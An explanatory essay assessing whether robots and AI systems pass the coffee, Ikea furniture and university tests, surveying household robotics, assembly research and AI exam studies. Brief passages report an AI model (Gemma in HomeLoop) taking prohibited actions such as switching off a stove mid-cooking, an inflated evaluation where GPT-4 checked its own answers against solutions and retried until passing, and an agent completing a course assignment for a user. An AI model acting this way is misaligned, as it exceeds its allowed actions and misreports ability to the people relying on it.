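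The same researchers built a prototype benchmark that happens to resemble the coffee test. It gives the model no demonstrations of the task, and the clock keeps running while the model thinks. On this benchmark, Astra had trouble working out how unfamiliar objects and mechanisms operate, and it lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

Physical execution looks like a larger obstacle than planning, though planning is also unsolved. In *PAIR*, the robots failed even when researchers gave them a correct plan. A study within the π0.7 research suggests that the hardware is partly responsible. Ten operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience of steering robots, each tried to fold a shirt using a pair of heavy industrial arms they had never used for that task. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7, which also had no laundry data from those arms, succeeded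 80% of the time. The operators failed about one time in five despite having general intelligence, so spilling coffee would not by itself show that a robot lacks it.

### Chores in unseen homes

No trial has tested a robot's ability to make coffee in many homes. Several have tested robots on other tasks in unseen homes, meaning homes where the developers collected no data to train or adjust the robot.

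Black and colleagues claimed in 2025 that π0.5 was the first system of its kind to clean a kitchen or bedroom in a home it had not been trained in. Its tasks lasted 10 to 15 minutes and included putting dishes in the sink, wiping up spills and making beds. The training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots working in real homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as different robots and the web.

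This variety helped π0.5 follow instructions. Physical Intelligence found that π0.5 followed them 94% of the time in conditions unlike its training data, but only 33% of the time when trained without the data from stationary robots in many other homes. Finishing the job was harder. The fully trained version succeeded 83% of the time, even in conditions more like its training data. Rivière and Denain add that it often doesn't succeed on the first try.

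The company tested π0.7 in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. The robot received 14 sets of three to six instructions, which involved tidying, moving furniture parts such as drawers, and cleaning up spills. Ai and colleagues report a high success rate, but it is the share of individual instructions the robot followed correctly, not whole sets. If a robot followed 90% of its instructions and its failures were independent, it would complete a set of six without a mistake only 53% of the time.

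The robotics company Figure has published the result closest to what the coffee test requires. Gulf News reports that the company took a humanoid running its Helix 2.5 system to 30 unseen homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had to put scattered living-room objects in a basket, fold towels and put them away, and make beds. Figure reports a whole-task success rate of 56%, compared with 9% for an otherwise comparable model without pretraining, the broad training that precedes training on particular chores.

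Nobody has independently checked these company figures. Gulf News does not give the number of attempts. If the robot tried each chore once in each home, there were 90 attempts, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 66%. Figure also used a fixed version of the system for each task, so it is unclear whether one network could do all three. However, the scoring was fairly strict: *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the company counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure.

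The improvement from 9% to 56% of chores completed is probably Figure's most informative result. Suppose each chore had ten independent steps. The success rate per step would then have risen from about 79% to 94%, so pretraining would have cut the failure rate per step by almost a factor of four. To complete 90% of chores, the robot would have to succeed at about 99% of steps, which would require cutting failures by another factor of five. That would be hard, but not obviously harder than the gain Figure has just reported. At the current 56% success rate, a robot would have roughly one chance in 36 million of getting through thirty homes without a failure.

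Figure pretrained on videos of people. Its *Introducing Index* describes an app through which people record themselves cooking, cleaning and working, and for which the company has paid out $15 million. Users upload 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day, before Figure filters out duplicates and poor recordings. That daily total is nearly as many hours as Hall's 10-year-old has been awake. The dataset has 373 different tasks and 116 environments for every 1,000 hours collected.

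Helix 2.5 therefore learns far less efficiently than Hall's child. But Index suggests that Figure isn't building a narrow robot for each chore. The recordings range from laundry to oil changes, and Figure invites people to film themselves serving guests at a café. If a future Helix makes coffee in strangers' homes, it will probably have learned from a great many recordings of people making coffee.

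Apple's HALO has a much higher success rate than Helix 2.5, but at a different kind of task. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026) report that a humanoid succeeded in 91% of 360 trials in six homes that nobody had scanned or mapped. The trials covered six whole-body skills, including sitting on chairs, walking to named objects, stepping sideways through half-open doors, crawling under tables and pushing boxes. None of these five involves picking up a cup. The 91% measures how well the robot moves around an unfamiliar home and positions its body, which would help it reach the kitchen.

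HALO's training is still remarkable because it used no recordings from real homes. The researchers had a computer generate 1,000 living rooms, offices and bedrooms, along with 300 hours of movement through them. If simulated training worked equally well for handling objects, companies would have much less need for people in gloves to demonstrate tasks like pouring coffee. But simulating a kitchen well enough for that is harder, because an error of a few centimetres that is acceptable when a robot crosses a room is too large when it pours hot water into a mug.

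Six homes are a small sample, which can hide failures that would appear in other homes. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated test, had Google's language model Gemma carry out domestic tasks in one main house and then in ten others. Gemma passed 42% of the 174 combinations of home and task in the other homes, compared with 60% of the matching cases in the main house. Of the 11 different tasks it had passed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one other home.

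Gemma also did things the rules prohibited in 15 of the episodes in other homes, compared with none in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the task arose, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. The test measured judgement, and a scripted program had already shown that all the tasks were possible. A robot that behaved like this in the coffee test might make the coffee but interrupt the householder's cooking.

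### Who is steering

A video of a robot doing a chore may show the skill of a remote human operator, because teleoperation is still common. 1X sells its humanoid NEO with remote supervision by a company expert for chores the robot can't yet do alone. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an assessment by *MIT Technology Review* that NEO still needs an operator for most tasks. Rivière and Denain found that NEO's plant-watering demonstration did not seem to be autonomous either. They also report that Loki Robotics' cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, though the company said that many unusual situations had required teleoperation.

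This arrangement makes commercial sense because customers get a useful robot sooner, and the company can collect recordings of the chores its robot failed at.

Companies increasingly deny using teleoperation in their demonstrations. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes every video on the page as fully autonomous, including one in which the robot, with its hands full, nudges a drawer shut with its hip and raises a dishwasher door with its foot. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but viewers can't verify it from a video. Rivière and Denain also note that Figure had not shown the dishwasher task in a new kitchen.

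### The trials against Hall's rules

The table compares the main trials with the requirements in Hall's rules. "No" means the trial did not include that part of the test, even if the robot might be capable of it. "Not shown" means the robot may have done it, but the public description does not confirm it.

| Trial | Unseen home | Supplies found | Unfamiliar machine operated | Conversation with householder | Coffee served | No teleoperation |
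|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh arm | Not shown | Mug | No | Instruction only | Made | Yes |
| Memo, espresso | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| π0.7, espresso | Not shown | Not shown | No | No | Made | Yes |
| π0.7, air fryer | New setting | Not shown | Yes, with coaching | Coaching only | No | Yes |
| π0.5 and π0.7, tidying | Yes | No | No | Instructions only | No | Yes |
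| Helix 2.5 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, by the company's account |
| HALO | Yes | No | No | Instructions only | No | Yes |
| HomeBody | Laboratory kitchen | Medicine in a drawer | No | Request only | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a person's hands | Yes | Coffee and mug, not the kettle | Gas stove, with help | By text | Made | No, a person did the handling |

None of these robots has been shown making coffee in an unseen home, although some have made coffee and others have done other tasks in unseen homes. There is especially little evidence about conversation. People gave the robots instructions, but no trial had a robot explain itself to a stranger at the door, ask how she took her coffee and act on the answer. Language models can hold such a conversation, so this is probably one of the easier gaps to close.

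Speed might also be a problem. Rivière and Denain found that robots took two to ten times as long as people to do household tasks. If a person needs seven minutes, a robot that takes four times as long would finish in 28 minutes, just within a half-hour limit, but one that takes ten times as long would need 70 minutes.

Success rates for the separate parts can't be multiplied to estimate a rate for the whole test, because they come from different robots and homes. But the best reported rate for chores a robot had been trained to do, in homes it had not seen, is 56%, and those chores did not involve an unfamiliar appliance or hot liquid. Probably no robot known by December 2026 could pass the full test in most homes. A pass in a single, fairly convenient home is more plausible, perhaps after several attempts in other homes.

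The lack of a published attempt is weak evidence that no robot can pass yet, since a company whose robot could make coffee for strangers would probably film it as an advertisement. But companies also work on what customers want most, which is laundry folding and cleaning according to the surveys that Rivière and Denain cite. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 3 December 2026) still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks that robots had taken on. That may slightly understate their ability, since DYNA Robotics had already folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, with 99% meeting the quality standard. However, those were simple, uniform towels for laundry businesses, and the robots didn't have to find them in an unfamiliar home.

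## The furniture test: a pass by a narrow system

A team can run the furniture test in its own laboratory, without needing access to someone's home. In the best-known version, a machine looks at the parts and instructions of a flat-pack product and assembles it correctly. In 2018 two industrial robot arms in Singapore put together the frame of an Ikea chair in about 20 minutes. This looks very much like a pass, although the engineers had coded the order of the steps beforehand and the system never used the printed instructions.

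### Who proposed the test

In *Am I Human?*, an article for Scientific American, Gary Marcus (2017), a psychologist who directed Uber's AI laboratory that year, credits the test to Charles Ortiz, who ran an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance. People often credit it to Marcus himself. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, for example, listed it in 2024 as "The Ikea test (Marcus)". Marcus's own idea was a program that could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it.

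Both proposals were part of an effort to replace the Turing test with a competition of several events. In January 2015 Marcus, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso brought about 50 researchers to Austin, Texas, to discuss it. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016), the introduction to a special issue of *AI Magazine*, again credits Ortiz with the construction challenge and summarises it as "build something given a bag of parts". The magazine Nautilus described a version jokingly titled "The IKEA Challenge", in which the robot reads the instructions, picks the right piece and holds it while a human teammate turns the screw.

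Ortiz proposed the test, and Marcus helped to organise the workshop and publicise the results. The fullest popular description is by the journalist John Pavlus, in a box printed with Marcus's 2017 article. In one track, a robot builds a structure from a pile of parts, using spoken, written and illustrated instructions. Pavlus gives Ikea furniture as an example. In another, the robot gets toy blocks and increasingly open-ended requests, such as to build a house and then attach a garage. At the end of each track, the robot must explain what it did.

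Wikipedia's version keeps the furniture but leaves out the blocks and the explanation. Neither version specifies who chooses the product or when the robot's builders find out what it is.

This omission weakens the claim in Pavlus's box that the test is "essentially impossible to game". Ortiz said he didn't know how anyone would game it, unless someone put instructions on the internet for building everything ever built. That is a good argument if the robot could be asked to build any object, but if the robot's builders know which chair it will be given, they only need instructions for that chair.

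### Two arms and a chair frame

Suárez-Ruiz, Zhou and Pham ran the Singapore experiment at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). They bought a STEFAN chair kit from a local Ikea store and laid out the parts at random, they report in *Can robots assemble an IKEA chair?* (2018). They used two ordinary industrial arms with simple grippers, force sensors in the wrists and a 3D camera. Earlier Ikea robots had needed custom-made hands, according to PBS.

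The system began by taking 3D pictures of the scene and matching them to stored models of the chair's parts. This took three seconds. It had to locate the parts to within about two millimetres, or the pins would miss their holes.

Planning the movements took 11 minutes and 21 seconds, more than half the total. The software grew two branching sets of possible movements, one from the arm's current position and one from its target, until they joined to form a path without collisions. When a piece needed both arms, the software planned a path for the piece itself and checked at each point that both arms could follow it.

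The movements themselves took 8 minutes and 55 seconds. Inserting the wooden pins was much of the difficulty. An arm pressed each pin against the surface with a force of 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms, and slid it in a spiral. When the resistance disappeared, the pin was over the hole and the arm pushed it in. All 28 insertions succeeded, and the whole job took 20 minutes and 19 seconds in a single take.

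The software located the parts, planned how to move them and corrected small errors by touch. People supplied the models of the parts and the order of the operations, which Scientific American puts at about 50 steps. Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues say that coding this sequence took considerable engineering effort.

The arms viewed the parts, as the short version of the test requires, although they had stored models to help them. They did not view the instructions, which the short version also requires. They assembled the frame correctly but left out the seat and the stabilising screws, so the product was unfinished. Pavlus's version also requires an explanation, and the arms gave none.

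On a strict reading, then, the robot failed. But it would have needed only more engineering of the same kind to handle the seat and screws, and a team could nominally satisfy the instruction clause by holding the manual up to the camera, even if the software didn't use it. A judge who compared the parts with the finished chair would then have recorded a pass. The system would still have been narrow, because people would have had to write a new sequence before it could build a different chair.

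IKEABot, an older robot system, had the opposite strengths. *AssemblyLens* (2026), a study of how blind people and people with low vision assemble furniture, notes that IKEABot inferred its assembly plans from geometric specifications. Like the NTU arms, it didn't read a manual, but it worked out more of the plan than they did.

### Reading the manual

According to NTU, the researchers planned to have the robot learn from a demonstration, the instruction manual or a picture of the finished chair. Other groups have since made progress on learning from manuals.

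*Manual2Skill* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divided the job between three programs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that accepts pictures, compares the manual with an image of the parts and lists which ones to join at each step. A second network uses the drawing for that step to predict how the parts should sit relative to each other. Motion-planning software then moves the arms.

The researchers tested GPT-4o's planning on 102 Ikea items. Its plan was entirely correct for 62% of the 50 items with six parts or fewer. For larger items, about 13% of the steps were right, compared with 69% for the small items, and none were right for the four items with 14 or more parts. These are the best scores from five runs, but the average for small items was only about five points lower.

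The researchers also helped GPT-4o by cropping the manual pages to show only the furniture, because the nails, human figures and speech bubbles led to errors. With uncropped pages, the share of correct steps for small items fell from 69% to 42%.

In simulation, the full system assembled 29 of the 50 small items. The simulation moved the parts without robot arms, so a bad grip couldn't spoil an attempt. With real arms, the researchers tried a stool, a metal shelf, a chair and a box, ten times each. The system completed an average of 60% of the steps for the stool and 85% for the box, with the other two in between. The robots brought the pieces together, but people fastened them by hand. NTU's arms had done the insertions themselves, and done them well.

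Later that year, the same group turned to fastening in *Manual2Skill++* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the manuals for 21 products, 11 of them from Ikea, and pictures with every possible attachment point numbered. The model had to identify which points each screw, dowel or joint connects. It got every connection right in 49% of the steps.

In simulation, connections succeeded between 74% and 82% of the time, depending on the product. One chair needed 22 connections, each with a 77% success rate. If failures were independent and the robot could not retry, it would finish the chair about 0.3% of the time. The NTU arms had made all 28 of their insertions on a chair their engineers knew well. Even the simulated system relied on exact 3D models on which people had marked every hole.

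A model also has to choose the right screw from a bag of similar ones. *CAPER* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 Ikea products kept out of the training data. The system produced plans for only ten of them and got 23% of 297 steps right, with the missing plans counted as failures. It also checks each plan against the parts list and, if the plan uses too many of a part, deletes the least certain uses. This prevents the robot from looking for a ninth screw in a bag of eight, but it leaves a gap in the plan instead of finding the correct screw.

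It can be hard to tell how much a model's plan depends on the manual. *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 102 Ikea items with and without their manuals. Its plans were exactly right for 8.8% of items (about nine) with the full manual and 3.9% (about four) without it. Most plans were partly right in both cases, so GPT-4o could evidently draw on a fair amount of prior knowledge about how furniture fits together. Such knowledge is useful, and people have it too, but it makes a correctly assembled stool weak evidence that a machine can follow instructions.

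All these manual-reading results come from older or fairly small models, so they probably understate what the best models could do by late 2026. *AssemblyWorld* (2026) tested newer models on virtual 3D assembly. OpenAI's Astra succeeded at 90% of the tasks that required fitting two broken pieces together, but only 40% of those that required assembling multi-part furniture from an image. Anthropic's Fable succeeded at 90% and 25%, respectively. Planning is improving, but furniture with many parts is still difficult even in a virtual setting, where nothing can slip or jam.

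### Learning one product at a time

Other researchers train robots on demonstrations instead of the manual, as the makers of household robots do. Much of the earlier research used miniature furniture, but Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FurnitureVLA*, used three full-size Ikea products (the LACK side table, the KALLAX shelf and the IVAR chair). They took π0.5, Physical Intelligence's household model, and trained it further on 500 simulated demonstrations of each product. The retrained model completed the table in 98% of simulated attempts, the shelf in 85% and the chair in 56%.

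Without the extra training, π0.5 completed none of them. It had cleaned kitchens in unseen homes, but that skill didn't carry over to furniture. The researchers did not report a test on a fourth product, so the results don't show whether the trained model had learned to assemble furniture in general or only these three items.

Ma and colleagues also tried the chair on real robot arms, after collecting 100 demonstrations by teleoperation. The robot completed the chair in six of 15 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 16% to 68%. The parts always started within a few centimetres of their usual positions, and magnets in the screw holes held the chair together. Ma and colleagues say that real screws would require much higher precision.

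Robots can drive screws, but not very reliably. In *A3D* (2026), a pair of real arms succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts at a screwing task with varied furniture, and in 9 of 15 attempts at picking up a part.

*On-Demand Robotic Assembly via Differentiable Geometric Part Repair* (2026) describes a system that does not need to know the product in advance. A person asks for an object in words, and the system designs it from wooden blocks and screws them together. The researchers tried ten requests. A robot in the furniture test must use the parts it is given, but this system altered the blocks where necessary to suit the robot. It usually made them thinner so that a 25-millimetre screw could pass through both blocks being joined. Some of the wood still split.

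### Rules that would block the shortcut

When engineers know the product in advance, they can work out how to assemble it and leave the robot to carry out their plan. They can write out the sequence of steps, mark the holes on a 3D model or record a hundred demonstrations. The finished chair looks the same whether the engineers or the robot worked out the assembly, so the rules have to control how engineers prepare the robot before the test.

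The organisers should reveal the product on the day of the test, after the team has handed over the robot. The team should not then be allowed to write code for the product, crop the manual, supply models of the parts or demonstrate the assembly. The robot could still scan the parts and write its own code, because a machine that can program itself from a manual has understood the manual in the way this test requires.

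Choosing at random from the Ikea catalogue wouldn't be enough. If a team had prepared for 80% of the catalogue and the organisers drew five products, the team would have prepared for all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ is 0.33). Ortiz's exception is also closer to reality than in 2017, because researchers now have collections of Ikea manuals with matching 3D models. Commissioning furniture that has never been sold would be safer. The designer could include two panels that look interchangeable but aren't, and show their correct positions only in the manual. A robot relying on general knowledge of furniture would often misplace them.

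The products should come with their ordinary screws and dowels, and the robot should have to build several in a row without adjustments in between. Each should be a different kind of furniture, so that skill with chairs alone isn't enough. Requiring several builds would also make a lucky pass less likely. A robot that finished any given product 40% of the time, about the rate of the real arms with the magnetic chair, would finish three in a row only about 6% of the time.

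## The university test: enrolling, attending and earning a degree

Goertzel proposed the university test in September 2012, in a *New Scientist* article titled "What counts as a conscious thinking machine?" In the wording that MIRI quotes, the robot must take classes "in the same way as humans" and get a degree. This takes years, whereas a robot can attempt the coffee or furniture test in an afternoon. AI systems can now do much of the written work for a degree, and a few universities have enrolled machines, but as of December 2026 no machine is known to have earned a degree this way.

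### What a degree requires

Goertzel named no subject, university or minimum grade. To earn any ordinary degree, the machine must gain admission, attend classes, hand in coursework and sit exams. In many subjects it must also work with other students, and in science and engineering it must do laboratory experiments.

To earn a degree, a machine has to keep passing courses for years. An American bachelor's degree usually takes 120 credits, and each credit represents about an hour of class and two hours of private study a week over a 15-week semester. That is about 5,400 hours of work over roughly 40 courses, and students need to remember the earlier courses to follow the later ones.

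The phrase "in the same way as humans" could mean that the machine needs a body and must attend lectures in person. That seems too strict, since many people now earn degrees entirely online. Georgia Tech, for example, has offered an online master's degree in computer science since 2014. The phrase could also mean that the machine must learn from the same lectures, books and teachers as other students, without engineers reworking it for each course. This second reading is much better at excluding narrow systems.

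In the popular version of the test, as described on Wikipedia in 2024, a machine only has to enrol, pass the same classes as people and obtain a degree. Wikipedia added that language models could already pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. The *Virtual Humans* blog separately lists an easier "online student test", in which an AI takes a single online course as an ordinary student would.

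Goertzel would probably have objected to the idea that a machine that has passed a quarter of its university courses is a quarter of the way to general intelligence. In the abstract of his 2014 survey, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he calls graduation from elementary school or university a relatively straightforward measure of human-level AI, but describes measures of partial progress as controversial. A machine can take the courses that suit it first, and passes in subjects with written exams would say little about its chances in a chemistry laboratory.

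### A classroom without eyes or legs

A few months before his *New Scientist* article, Goertzel co-authored a roadmap paper with Adams and colleagues that included a different school test. In this scenario, an AI system joins a real high-school class through virtual reality.

The system doesn't need to see, recognise speech or keep its balance. It attends class in a simplified virtual classroom, which the real class sees on a big screen. Cameras and software track the real teacher and students and move their avatars to match. If the software can't recognise what people say or do, hidden staff can do it instead, and the students are not supposed to know about them. The system receives its textbooks in electronic form.

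Adams and colleagues waived these abilities so that researchers could study higher ones without waiting for better robots. They were much stricter about how the system learns, requiring it to make academic progress at the pace of a human student. In one sample task that illustrates this progress, the system starts with a few basic concepts, such as a number, a variable and a function, and learns to solve a textbook's problems by the methods it teaches, moving from simple problems to advanced ones and from one field to another.

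The examiners would also grade how the machine approaches problems, using measures that psychologists developed for students who direct their own learning. They would survey its classmates to help judge its social performance. Adams and colleagues suggested measuring whether its presence helped or hindered the other students' learning.

A university normally does none of this. Students can graduate even if their classmates find them tiresome, or if they learn nothing from the lectures and read the book instead. A machine therefore needs less sensory ability in the high-school scenario than in Goertzel's test, but must meet a higher standard of behaviour. The scenario is also better for detecting learning because it tracks the system's progress from a known starting point.

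The hidden staff are a weakness because anyone who turns a noisy discussion into tidy symbols has to decide who was talking to whom and which remarks mattered, which is part of what a student has to understand. The organisers would need to limit the staff to transcription, much as the coffee test needs to exclude remote operators.

### The robot that failed to get into Tokyo

The best-known attempt to get an AI admitted to a university was Japan's Todai Robot project, named after the University of Tokyo's nickname. The National Institute of Informatics started it in 2011 under the mathematician Noriko Arai. Giant Freakin Robot's *Can An Artificial Intelligence Get Into The University Of Tokyo?* quotes her as saying "passing the exam is not really an important research issue". She wanted a concrete goal that would let researchers compare AI with 18-year-old students.

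Academe Blog's *But Will My Robot Students Have Names and How Will I Remember* (2015) quotes the timetable from *Wired*: a high score on the National Center Test, the standard admissions exam, by 2016, and a place at the university by 2021. The system was software and didn't need a robot's body, because the project was about the exam.

Inverse's *Is the Turing Test the Last Word in Robot Intelligence?* explains why the exam was hard for a machine. A mathematics question may describe a situation in ordinary language and leave the candidate to construct the equation. Even a simple history question is difficult for a program that misreads the syntax. The University of Tokyo's own exam also requires essays, which Inverse presumed the machine would not be allowed to plagiarise.

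Todai did something close to that. In a 2017 TED talk, Arai explained that it composed its history essays by choosing and combining sentences from textbooks and Wikipedia. It outscored most students on one essay, although she insisted that it understood none of what it wrote.

On a mock Center Test in 2015, Todai scored 511 out of 950, against a national average of about 416. The following year it scored 525. Its standard score was 57.1, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, which put it ahead of roughly three-quarters of candidates. That was high enough for admission to many Japanese universities, but not to the University of Tokyo.

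The institute gave up the admission goal in 2016. UCLA Faculty Association's *From Inside Higher Ed* (2016) relays the explanation that the system's limitations would make certain exam questions hard for it to process. Todai could match and retrieve text, and solve mathematics problems once they were in the right form, but its score had almost stopped rising because it couldn't reliably work out what a passage meant.

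That decision made sense given the methods of the time, but later methods did better. In 2025 the Tokyo company LifePrompt reported that OpenAI's o1, a general-purpose language model not built for the exam, had scored above the pass mark on the university's own entrance papers. Because o1 is much more general than Todai, its success is some evidence that hard, varied exams reward generality, but not that o1 could have completed the degree.

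The difficulty of admission also varies widely between institutions. California's community colleges accept nearly everyone, and criminals have enrolled fake students there to collect financial aid. If enrolment alone counted, a machine could pass the test by submitting a web form with a stolen identity.

### Machines enrolled in name

Several universities have since admitted machines openly. Each case has a different weakness as a test.

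BINA48 was the first to attract much attention. Daily Nous' *Robot Takes Philosophy of Love Course* describes it as a head and shoulders mounted on a frame, which Hanson Robotics developed in 2010 and the Terasem Movement Foundation owns. In the autumn of 2017 it joined a class on the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. According to Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017), the course lasted 16 weeks, and BINA48 had 31 classmates and received a grade of "superior quality".

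*Bina48 the Android Goes to College* (McKensie, 2017) reports that Bina48 joined course discussions, gave a presentation with a student partner and took part in a debate with students from another institution. MediaPost's *Robot Completes College Course (It Passed)* adds that it attended by Skype and took part in the exam, and cites the university's statement that it completed all the assignments.

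The marking is a problem because William Barry, who taught the course, had also worked with BINA48's developers to prepare it for college. He said he wanted to improve the robot's ability to build rapport with classmates and to calm students' worries about AI. Those are reasonable aims for a teaching project, but they gave him an interest in the outcome, and we can't tell from the grade how BINA48's answers compared with anyone else's. In a philosophy discussion, a vague or odd remark can also pass for a deep one. Finally, this was only one of the 40 or so courses in a degree.

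The University of Applied Arts Vienna admitted an AI system called Flynn to its digital art programme in 2025. Two students there, Chiara Kristler and Marcin Ratajczyk, had created it. Flynn applied with a portfolio and was interviewed, so its admission was closer to the ordinary procedure than BINA48's. Its creators then gave it course material and had it follow classes and keep a diary.

Flynn is partly a work of art about what it means to be a student, which gave an art school good reason to accept it. The admissions panel could find the project interesting without concluding that Flynn had the abilities expected of a human applicant. Flynn also depended on its creators to bring it to class, so its work is hard to separate from theirs.

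In the same year, the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot, Xueba 01, to a four-year doctoral programme. The University of Shanghai for Science and Technology developed the robot with a company, DroidUp. The robot's field is Chinese opera, and its studies are to include stage performance, scriptwriting, set design and technical subjects such as motion control.

Xueba 01 is the only one of the three that has legs and whose programme would test it for years. But its admission grew out of a collaboration between two universities, not a competition with human applicants. It is scheduled to finish in 2029. By then its developers may have replaced most of its software and perhaps its body, so it will matter a good deal whether the robot itself did the learning. It would be behaving like a student if it learned a new gesture from its supervisor, but not if engineers retrained it overnight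 on a library of opera recordings.

A rule from Adams and colleagues would help here. A system may change its own structure, even drastically, as it develops, but its programmers may not make the changes for it.

### Coursework and exams

Most of the evidence on coursework comes from researchers who gave university assignments to language models that were not enrolled anywhere. Grading is the main weakness of many of these studies, and it failed badly in an early one.

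In June 2023 Zhang, Drori and colleagues released *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*. They collected 4,550 questions from the courses that MIT requires for degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science, and claimed that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, got a perfect score on a test set that excluded questions with images. Three MIT students soon discredited the claim. Some questions could not be answered from the information given, and others came with worked examples nearly identical to the question. GPT-4 also marked its own answers against the official solutions, and the system kept trying until an answer passed. The paper was withdrawn.

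A human candidate who could hand in one answer after another until the examiner nodded would also do very well.

Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful test in *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text-based questions from 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss federal university in Lausanne, using eight styles of prompt. They used GPT-4 to mark open answers and compared its marks with those of human graders on a sample. GPT-4 answered an average of 65.8% of the questions correctly, and at least one of the eight prompts produced a correct answer for 85.1% of them.

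The lower figure is the better guide to how GPT-4 would have done as a student. To reach the higher one, someone would have to pick the correct answer from the eight, and a student who could always do that would have little need for GPT-4. Even the lower figure would be enough to pass the non-project assessments of many core courses. The researchers worried mainly about what this meant for the value of a degree.

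Unlike the two studies above, *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine's work on examiners who believed that students had written it. The researchers invented 33 psychology students at the University of Reading and submitted GPT-4's exam answers in their names, for five modules across all years of the degree. The exams were unsupervised, so real students also wrote their answers at home. The markers did not know about the experiment.

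The markers flagged only 6% of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions scored half a degree class higher than the real students' answers, or about five marks out of 100, since most British degree classes are ten marks wide. A module's AI submissions would outscore an equal number of randomly chosen student submissions 83.4% of the time. The real students did better on only one module, which was in the final year.

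This is the cleanest result on written exams, because the markers had no stake in the machine's success and applied the university's usual standards. However, it covers one subject at one university, and the researchers had to give GPT-4 the questions and submit its answers. They also used a separate request for each answer and submitted the work under the names of 33 fictitious students, so the experiment did not test continuity between answers or across a single student's exams.

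A whole course is a better test of that. In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam and Ornik (2025) had ChatGPT do all the work for a semester-long undergraduate course in control systems at the University of Illinois. Control systems keep an aircraft level or a motor at a steady speed, and the course combines a good deal of mathematics with programming. The 115 pieces of work ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming projects and long written reports. The researchers followed a "minimal effort" rule, using ChatGPT as a lazy student might and not correcting its answers.

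ChatGPT earned 82.24%, a B, without attending class, slightly below the class average of 84.85%. It did best on structured assignments and worst on open-ended projects, roughly as one would expect if it were strongest on standard problems that appeared often in its training data. Some of the students may also have used ChatGPT, so the class average may not reflect people working alone.

OpenAI has replaced the models in these studies several times. Its newer models can read diagrams, run code to check their answers and work on a problem for much longer, so the marks from 2023 and 2024 almost certainly understate what a current model would get on the same written work. The older studies contain much less evidence about projects and laboratory courses, too little to assume the same improvement there.

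In the studies above, people found the assignments, copied them into a chat window and handed in the results. Newer systems called AI agents, which operate a browser or other software by themselves, can do these steps too. In October 2025 a developer posted a short video in which he told Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, to complete an assignment on the online course site Coursera, and Comet worked through it. Perplexity's chief executive replied publicly that people should absolutely not do this.

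An agent that logs in, finds out what is due and submits it has met more of Goertzel's test than a model that only answers questions. But short online courses are an easy case, because many require little more than opening the videos and passing a quiz. A recording of an agent doing one assignment also doesn't show how often it succeeds. A harder and more informative trial would be a full semester in which the agent had to notice a changed deadline, ask the teacher about an ambiguous question and use the comments on its first essay to improve the second.

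### Recall or learning

Suppose that a machine passed every exam in a degree. Whether this would show general intelligence depends largely on how it did so.

Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, gives several reasons for caution about using human exams to test machines. Computers have far larger and more reliable memories than people. An exam that samples a tenth of a course works for people because hardly anyone can memorise the whole subject without understanding some of it. A machine that has read the textbook, the solutions manual and twenty years of past papers may not need to understand the subject to pass.

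Examiners also calibrate difficulty for people. Davis gives the example of a program that could answer a school science question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but might not be able to say whether it is possible to fold a watermelon. No examiner would think of asking the second question because every candidate knows the answer. Davis was writing about the programs of around 2020, and current chatbots can answer the watermelon question. But his argument still applies to whatever gaps a machine has, because an exam written for people is unlikely to test for them.

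The machine may also use clues that the examiners didn't notice. Davis describes a collection of sentence pairs for which programs had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Researchers later found that a program could often give the right answer without reading the first sentence, because the people who wrote the pairs had habits such as adding a "not" to make a contradiction.

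Passing a demanding exam doesn't require general intelligence. MediaPost mentions a robot in China that passed the national medical licensing exam in 2017, scoring well above the required mark, but nobody took this to mean that it could have earned an engineering degree.

After Todai, Arai tested the reading of Japanese schoolchildren and found that many misunderstood plain sentences from their own textbooks. Some of them presumably passed exams by matching keywords, as Todai did. This makes exams look like a worse measure of understanding, even in people, but it also makes it a little unfair to dismiss a machine for succeeding the way some students do.

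A defender of the university test can reply that these objections apply to exams, whereas Goertzel asked for a degree. *My Computer Is an Honor Student* (2016) argues that standardized school tests should be a key part of a larger set of AI tests, because they ask a wide variety of questions and require common sense and knowledge of the world. It also says that other tests would have to cover abilities such as vision, robotics and dialogue. A degree with laboratory classes and seminars already requires some of these.

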